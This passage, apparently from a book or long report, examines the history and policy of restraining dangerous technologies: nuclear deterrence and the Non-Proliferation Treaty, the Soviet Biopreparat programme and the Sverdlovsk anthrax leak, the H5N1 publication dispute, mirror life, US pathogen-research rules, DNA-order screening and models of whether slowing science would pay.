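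The two rivals were also slow to learn how to watch each other. In the late 1950s American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the supposed missile gap became an issue in the 1960 election. Quist points out that secret reconnaissance flights had produced evidence against the gap, but the incumbent party's candidate could not reveal it. By September 1961 American intelligence had counted four Soviet missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The United States still went on to deploy more than a thousand. Satellites gave both governments a small part of Bohr's open world without requiring anyone's permission. This allowed them to sign limits on missiles in 1972 that each could verify from orbit.

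Deterrence probably explains why no government deliberately started a war with another nuclear power. But the short warning times that came with it made the false alarms more dangerous. Luck and the good sense of a few officers explain why at least some of those alarms did not lead to war.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, both wanted to prevent this, and they led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic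 Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, formally model this exchange of knowledge for restraint, which they treat as a pattern for other dangerous technologies. They say about 40 countries are able to develop nuclear weapons and nine have done so. A tenth, South Africa, built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

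The treaty required much less of its members than Baruch had asked of Stalin. Most had no weapons programme to give up, and each gained from its neighbours' restraint as well as its own. Inspectors had to account for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, but no international body had to own the industry. The treaty combined restrictions on weapons with partial sharing of knowledge, and it preserved the gap between the five nuclear powers and everyone else.

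It is uncertain how much of the restraint the treaty caused. States that did not want the bomb were the most willing to sign, and allies such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the role of alliances but think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo or give up nuclear weapons. Critics reply that this assistance also spreads the means to build such weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

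## Germ-weapons programmes in the United States and the Soviet Union

Biological weapons use microbes, or the toxins that living things make, to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed them during the early Cold War. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own soon afterwards. For the next twenty years the two countries were far from parity in this field, so the period is a useful test of whether parity protects against pathogens as its defenders think it does against nuclear weapons.

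### Nixon's decision in 1969

By the late 1960s the US Army had seven biological agents in its stockpile, some lethal and some meant only to incapacitate. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years, with filled munitions stored in refrigerated bunkers. President Richard Nixon ended the programme on 25 November 1969.

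Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had defended the programme by insisting that the United States had to match the Soviet ability to wage chemical and biological war. Nixon accepted this parity argument for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. The order recording his decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It renounced biological weapons completely, even for retaliation, and limited biological research to defence.

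Nixon had several reasons to treat the two differently. Officials doubted that germ weapons had much military use, because they take days to act and depend on the weather. Nixon also thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack. His speechwriter William Safire recalled that when he asked about keeping a few biological weapons as a deterrent, Nixon replied that the United States would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, and that American research would show them how. Nixon also faced political pressure after an Army nerve-gas test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

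The order still permitted research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where it was needed to develop defences. Such research is hard to avoid, since anyone designing a vaccine or detector has to know what an attack might look like. But it meant that a suspicious rival could mistake permitted American research for a weapons programme.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from the stalled talks on chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. They also promise to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful use.

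Whether something is legal therefore depends largely on its purpose. One country may keep a pathogen to test vaccines while another keeps the same pathogen, in a similar building, for an attack. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that the two superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research. The final text also has no system of on-site inspection. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the suspected country may hold the kind of veto there that Baruch had tried to rule out.

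Inspection would have been difficult in any case. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium and plutonium by weight, but microbes multiply, so a country can destroy a stock before a visit and regrow it from a small sample. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) said that peaceful and military research on disease were virtually indistinguishable, which made violations extremely hard to identify. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American commercial and defence secrets.

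### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928. Around the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise but answered to the Ministry of Defence. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the main history of the programme, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the staff at 65,000.

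Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the expansion largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He saw Soviet biology falling behind the West in genetic engineering, and he reportedly said that the party would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one weapon. Yefim Smirnov was the general in charge of biological weapons, and some colleagues in the Defence Ministry thought his programme ineffective and unnecessary. Both men had an interest in arguing that the United States would use genetic engineering to make weapons, although no such American programme existed. Heisenberg had won funding in 1942 with much the same argument about an American rival that did exist.

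It is unclear who in the Soviet Union believed that the Americans were still making germ weapons. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend briefings where officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, made this claim. Some of the scientists thought the briefings crude. Zilinskas expects that senior intelligence officers, who saw the raw reports, knew the American programme had ended, but that this knowledge may not have reached the military planners. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

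The United States had also given the Soviet Union a reason for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House learned of this only in early 1971 and had stopped it by the middle of the year.

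Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history of the programme that this false story might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from his interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists, that the story had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He notes that the Kremlin papers available to historians never mention the operation, but those papers begin in 1986, about fifteen years after the decision, so they are weak evidence either way. Most likely, many people inside the programme sincerely believed that the Americans were cheating, and this belief was useful to those who wanted the money.

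The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990. Hoffman (2010) published Kremlin documents from those months in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In one, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected to exchanging any information with the Americans because it would contradict earlier Soviet denials. In another, the Politburo member responsible for military industry gave President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme, so even the country's leader could not rely on what officials told him. But Leitenberg is certain, based on the Politburo papers, that Gorbachev knew the programme existed when he denied it to Western leaders. Gorbachev's successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the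 violation in 1992, but Russia later withdrew the admission.

### The Sverdlovsk release

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people east of the Urals. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals and does not normally spread between people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and later reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. The Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known.

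Outsiders argued about the cause for thirteen years. The CIA asked Meselson to look at its evidence. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted the theory of an accidental release, which relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. In 1988, after Soviet physicians presented their case in the United States, he and several colleagues thought the meat explanation was plausible but needed more evidence. They got access to the city in June 1992.

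Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from other sources, including a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They checked the list against gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and survivors. They could document 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

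They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, so they plotted where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived in it. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes in the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those two dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant about 50 kilometres from the compound. Autopsies had already shown that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

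Together these facts make the meat story very unlikely. In May 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, was also quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. How the spores got out is less certain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, blamed a filter that workers had removed and not replaced, but he had heard this second-hand. The toll could have been much higher, but the wind was blowing away from most of the city.

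### Why deterrence transfers poorly to pathogens

A weapon can deter only a rival that knows about it. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons against an aggressor that used them first. His colleagues considered this a gross indiscretion. After the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning germ weapons, any such announcement would have admitted a violation. Zilinskas notes that by hiding the programme Moscow gave up whatever deterrent value it had. The Soviet military wanted to be able to surprise an enemy with the weapons. Without a treaty, a country could display its germ weapons, but this would weaken them much more than it would weaken missiles, because a rival that knew which diseases to expect could prepare vaccines and drugs.

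The victim must also know whom to punish. Radar and satellites can show where a missile came from, but an outbreak may be natural, and people may fall ill long after an attack. At Sverdlovsk new cases appeared for nearly six weeks, although the evidence points to a release on a single day. Investigators now routinely compare the genome of anthrax from an outbreak with a database of known strains (Medical Xpress, 2016). The FBI used this kind of analysis after anthrax letters infected 22 people in the United States in 2001, killing five, and it led them to one of the US Army's own defensive laboratories. But the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, who died before trial, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

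Governments also make false accusations. The Soviet Union accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea, a charge Leitenberg considers fabricated. In 1981 the United States accused Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia of spreading toxins as "yellow rain", but scientists later found that the samples they examined were largely bee droppings. A government that retaliated on evidence like this could easily punish an innocent party.

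Because disease acts slowly, nobody has to decide within minutes whether to respond to a germ attack, so a false alarm is less likely to start a war. Germs also cannot destroy missiles in their silos, so they offer little prospect of a disarming first strike. Parity in germ weapons would therefore avoid some of the worst dangers of nuclear parity, but it would also lack most of the protection that nuclear parity provides.

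Mutual monitoring failed for most of the period, and only the United States showed anything like the openness Bohr had wanted from both sides. Satellite images could be used to count missile sites, but they could not show what was growing inside a laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgement that American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". The United States was careless with its secrets. It released reports on its old weapons that the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied, and when it tried to reclassify such documents in 2001, many had been in circulation for decades.

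Access to the other side's sites helped, but it was not always enough. Western experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Alibek wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured former American sites that December and found none. Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military laboratories too, but talks on how to do so failed in 1996. The laboratories were still closed when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

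These programmes also give little support to the hope that capable rivals would each develop defences. Soviet scientists were trying to make pathogens that existing vaccines and drugs would not stop. American researchers, however skilled, could hardly prepare for a threat they did not know about.

But every additional laboratory adds a chance of escape. The Soviet Union had accidents before Sverdlovsk. In 1937 the deputy director of a military institute infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine, travelled to Moscow before he felt ill, and infected two other people. All three died. In 1971 smallpox killed three people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. A former Soviet health official later attributed the outbreak to a weapons test on a nearby island, though others dispute this.

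The formula for the combined risk from n groups also applies to laboratories. If, for illustration, each of 45 facilities had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a release that killed people outside it, the chance of at least one release would be about 4.4% a year and 59% over twenty years. If the United States had kept a programme of the same size to preserve parity, the twenty-year chance for both programmes together would have been 83%. A release of anthrax stays mostly local, but an escaped contagious pathogen could become a shared accident.

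### Why neither side used the weapons

Neither superpower used germ weapons against the other, which a defender of parity can cite as evidence. But from the early 1970s the United States could not retaliate with germ weapons, so parity in them cannot explain why the Soviet Union still did not use its own. Japan did use germ weapons in the Second World War, spreading plague and other diseases in China, which had no means of retaliating in kind. China also had no other way to inflict comparable harm on Japan, so the case supports having some means of retaliation, not germ weapons in particular.

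Fear of infecting one's own side may partly explain the restraint. Zilinskas reasons that Soviet planners would have avoided contagious diseases in a war with China, because an epidemic could easily spread to neighbouring countries. But the Soviets also had agents that do not normally pass between people, so this fear would have affected which weapon they chose more than whether they used one.

Poor military value is a better explanation, since officials in both countries raised it in private. Doubters in the Soviet Defence Ministry thought growing nuclear forces made germ weapons redundant, and Nixon held a similar view. According to Leitenberg, Soviet systems for delivering germ weapons could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

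Nuclear deterrence probably did the most to prevent the use of germ weapons, though perhaps indirectly. The former Soviet scientists had never seen the war plans, but their best guess was that the weapons were meant for a major war, perhaps for use against the survivors of a nuclear exchange or against bases behind the front. If so, whatever prevented that war also kept the weapons from being used.

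A continuing American programme probably would not have restrained the Soviet one. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov won support by pointing to an American threat that did not exist, and a real one would have made their case easier to make. American weapons scientists might have recognised signs of the Soviet work sooner, but for most of the 1970s American intelligence had very little evidence to show them.

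## Withholding dangerous biology, from the bird flu papers to mirror life

The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons research because a treaty forbade it. Most research on dangerous pathogens today is civilian, and the scientists who do it build their careers on publishing. Restricting this research means persuading them, their funders or their journals to hold something back. The best-documented attempt involved two papers on bird flu.

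### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Virologists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, investigated this independently with US government funding. Each produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

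Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that can only advise, to review both. In December 2011 the board voted for redaction, unanimously according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted public health officials to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but the journals to omit the details needed to repeat the work. Approved researchers would still receive the full papers. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle, if the US government set up a mechanism to go with the redaction.

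In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, which they kept extending until it had lasted a year. Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) that the scientists defended their work as safe and important even while they paused it.

The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the World Health Organization held a meeting on the studies and both teams revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers suggested that the mutations did not produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Knowing the mutations might help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in birds. Redaction could also damage cooperation with countries where the virus was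 circulating, since the United States would seem to be withholding useful health information.

The vote to publish Kawaoka's paper was unanimous, but the vote on Fouchier's was 12 to 6. The six dissenters thought his altered viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper could therefore enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The eighteen experts had the same manuscript and briefings but disagreed about a basic property of the virus, which suggests how hard such judgements are for a journal editor.

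The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the board's advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the Dutch government was by then using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting his revised paper. He obtained a licence, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

### What redaction could have achieved

Redaction could not have hidden that the experiment worked, because Fouchier had already announced it. According to the board, both teams had used well-known techniques. A skilled laboratory that knew the goal was reachable could have repeated the search, and the two teams' success at about the same time suggests that a third would not have needed long. The bombing of Hiroshima had also revealed the main secret of the atomic bomb, that it worked, but a country that wanted to copy the bomb still needed uranium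 and huge factories, far more than a flu laboratory needs.

Redaction would have hindered only people with enough skill to follow the papers but not enough to find the mutations themselves. Nobody knows how many such people there are or how many would want to cause harm. Delaying them for a few years could have been valuable if governments had used the time to improve flu vaccines, for example, but less so if everyone had simply waited.

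Both teams would also have had to comply, since publishing either paper in full would have revealed one way of getting the result. Flu specialists in many countries also had a legitimate need for the details. If 100 of them had received the full papers and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Sharing the papers with fewer people would have reduced that risk but made the data less useful for watching the virus. In March 2012 the board noted that no workable system for controlled access existed and that many of the obstacles were legal.

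Redaction also does not reduce the risk of an accident, because the viruses remain in the laboratory. The moratorium did reduce that risk while it lasted. Both measures came after the riskiest experiments were over, and the board concluded that reviewers should assess such work before it starts rather than when a manuscript is ready.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) quantified the unilateralist's curse, which had already undone Szilard's pact of 1939. Suppose several groups can each publish a result, and each will do so only if it thinks publication would benefit the world. Their estimates contain errors, and one overly optimistic group is enough to release the result.

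Let V be the true value of publishing, measured in units of the typical size of the groups' errors (one standard deviation). Suppose that V is −1, so publication is harmful. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a group will wrongly favour publishing when its error is greater than +1, which has a probability p of about 16%. If N groups judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

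1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Groups able to publish | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

No group in this example is reckless or selfish, and each is right 84% of the time. The same formula gives the risk from n groups that might each cause a catastrophe. It also has the same consequence for parity, because keeping several groups at the same level means that several can publish whatever any of them discovers.

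The example assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Virologists who trained together and apply to the same funders will often make the same mistakes, so one of them is less likely to publish what the others withhold, but they may all be wrong. Real scientists also gain from publishing, which makes it more likely that one of them will publish.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their evidence first, although when a discovery is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share the evidence at all. Or each could require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, two groups should each publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 units, and four groups only if it exceeds 1. A simpler rule is to vote and abide by the result. American microbiologists did something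 similar in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

The curse also works in reverse. If every party must consent before a paper can appear, the most pessimistic one decides, and too little gets published. Giving each government involved a veto over flu research would have this effect.

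One objection is that people who ignored their peers have sometimes done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the others with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse may have corrected an opposite bias. Modern science has less need of that correction because it rewards originality and being first. Their reply is persuasive for pathogens, where a mistake can be irreversible, but less so for leaks about government misconduct, where the people who share the secret often have an interest in keeping it.

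The synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer seems to circulate in nature, is a common example of the curse. Smallpox officially survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and for decades control of those stocks was the main safeguard against its return. In 2016 Ryan Noyce, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox from commercially made DNA. They hoped to use it as a safer smallpox vaccine and to show that someone could now rebuild a virus like smallpox without a sample.

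Many virologists had thought this possible, and several other laboratories could probably have done it but either did not want to or did not think it worthwhile. Two journals rejected the paper, one partly because of the burden of dual-use review, before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. The laboratories and then the journals were therefore two groups of potential unilateralists, and only one member of each had to go ahead.

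The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argued in 2018 that the benefits were small, because there were safer ways to warn governments and modern smallpox vaccines already existed. Defenders could say that a demonstration made the warning more convincing. But the paper also gave other people a worked example, which governments cannot take back if they later decide that the warning was unnecessary.

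### Mirror life

A technology is easier to hold back before anyone has it, and nobody has yet made a mirror organism. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars, and a mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

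In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria. Immune systems detect microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or might respond too weakly. The viruses that infect natural bacteria could not infect it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create them, and that funders not support the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real. They did not object to most work on mirror-image molecules.

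Some critics think the danger is too speculative to justify a ban. A mirror bacterium might grow slowly or starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Supporters of restraint can reply that nobody could test this conclusively without building the organism, and that an error could not be undone. The benefits of waiting also seem large compared with the drawbacks, because the drugs chemists want to make do not require a living mirror cell.

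Deciding where research should stop is harder. A mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. If scientists renounce only the finished organism, they may bring it within reach of someone who has made no such promise, but renouncing the ribosome too would mean giving up its benefits for drug production. The warning itself could also attract people who want to cause harm, though this is less worrying than publishing instructions for making an existing virus because no one could act on the warning for a long time.

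No government has passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense yet, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). But in July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

The conditions for restraint are much better for mirror life than they were for H5N1. Only a few laboratories have the relevant skills, the project would take years of expensive work, and several of the people best placed to do it have promised not to. No army or company has an obvious reason to want the organism. Low demand also helped the bans on human cloning and blinding lasers hold. Parity would offer no protection, because a second laboratory with its own mirror bacteria could not recall those that escaped from the first. But more groups will be able to make mirror bacteria as the tools improve, so the promise among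 today's few specialists will have to become a rule that binds many more people.

### American rules on pathogen research

The H5N1 dispute showed that the United States had no general policy for research that could make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In March 2012, the government announced a first set of rules, which required extra review of federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if the work was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit.

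In 2014 government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these mistakes involved deliberately enhanced pathogens, but they showed that even leading laboratories make serious errors. That October the White House stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

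The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause for its own grants in December 2017, when it introduced a review above the level of the funding agency. One criterion was that the pathogen to be created must be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would probably never arise outside the laboratory, studying it offers little protection, and the research becomes the main way it could cause a pandemic.

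The system reviewed only four proposals in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work never reached the reviewers, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

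In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that extended special review to more experiments. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) links the policy to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. Whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals remains unresolved. The policy dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which Epstein considers an important loss. Like its predecessors, it covered only government-funded research.

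President Donald Trump ordered a replacement for the policy on 5 May 2025, before it had taken effect. His executive order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. 虎嗅网 reports that NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic.

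The replacement policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research in seven categories if the research could have significant negative consequences for society. The categories include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it to resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers all biological agents rather than a fixed list. Work that might fall into one of the categories goes to a single independent review body, and scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no concern. This addresses the weakness of the 2017 system, under which so few projects were referred for review.

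Scientists mainly complain that the categories are vague. Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the policy will weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Much depends on the guidance that agencies must issue within 180 days, by mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions continue until that guidance and the new review body are in place.

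The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern". This reduces the chance that American money will pay for a dangerous experiment abroad, but it also removes a source of information. NIH's grant for the Wuhan work required the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The system worked badly, and NIH later said the American organisation holding the grant had not promptly reported a relevant result. Without a grant, however, researchers have no such duty to report to NIH.

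An American president cannot stop privately funded or foreign research by changing the terms of federal grants. The policy states that a complete halt would need new legislation, and it sets up a working group to consider the options. For now, it slows federally funded laboratories while others can continue. That is still useful if American grants fund much of the riskiest work, as they did for both H5N1 papers.

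### Screening DNA orders and limiting AI training data

Other restrictions apply to materials. Anyone who wants to build a virus without a sample needs its DNA or RNA, and most laboratories buy long pieces of DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The leading firms have done this voluntarily since 2009. In April 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. Trump's order of May 2025 called for the policy to be revised within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline.

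Unlike redaction, screening can still work after the information is public. The genome of the 1918 pandemic flu virus has been in open databases for two decades, and a supplier can still refuse to make it. But a buyer needs only one careless supplier, so voluntary screening has the same weakness as voluntary withholding. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 virus.

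AI also makes screening harder, because design tools can produce proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed many such designs. A fix they developed with suppliers caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. They also withheld the sensitive details, which an independent organisation now releases only to people it has vetted. The H5N1 reviewers had wanted this kind of controlled access in 2012. It was easier to arrange here because only a few software developers and DNA suppliers needed the details, whereas flu surveillance involves laboratories all over the world.

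Some developers of biological AI models also limit the data they train on. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences released in February 2025, so the model performed poorly on those viruses. But anyone could download it, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on virus genomes from public databases. Leaving out publicly available data therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. Early in 2026 a group of scientists proposed in *Science* that most biological data should remain open, with access controls for the small part that would help a model most in designing dangerous pathogens. Such controls would be most effective for unpublished experimental results, such as measurements of how particular mutations affect transmission.

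American policy does not require any of this. The July 2026 rules apply when a scientist proposes to make a computer-designed organism, but they prohibit purely computational work only if it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the use of AI in biology.

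### Would slowing science pay?

These measures target particular experiments or materials. Slowing all science would not require predicting which research is dangerous, but would delay medicines and economic growth. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates whether slowing science would be worth those delays.

The model compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Clancy, an economist, assumes that science will eventually, perhaps around 2038, make it possible for small groups to engineer much deadlier pandemics. He calls what follows the "time of perils". Stopping science for a year delays the start of this period by a year, but it also lowers incomes by 0.25% in all later years and slows the decline in death rates from ordinary causes.

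The benefits of science arrive late in Clancy's model. He allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered pandemic could spread within weeks. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that something, such as AI transforming the economy, makes past trends useless as a guide. This assumption gives distant benefits less weight, which favours a pause.

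He introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of that period. One more year of danger costs the child and the future grandchild a fraction d of a lifetime's welfare each, or 2d in total. The year of science that brings this danger forward benefits only the grandchild, whose lifetime welfare rises by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. The two sides balance when

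2d = 0.125% + 0.261%,

so d is about 0.19%. If the extra risk is lower than that, the parent should want science to continue. The full model puts the break-even point slightly lower, at about 0.13% to 0.15% a year. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021.

For estimates of the actual risk, Clancy uses a tournament in which up to 89 "superforecasters", generalists with good records on short-term questions, and 14 biosecurity experts debated long-run dangers with one another. He derives these figures from their answers:

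| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly chance of human extinction from one | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is worthwhile, in years of present world welfare | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 470 |

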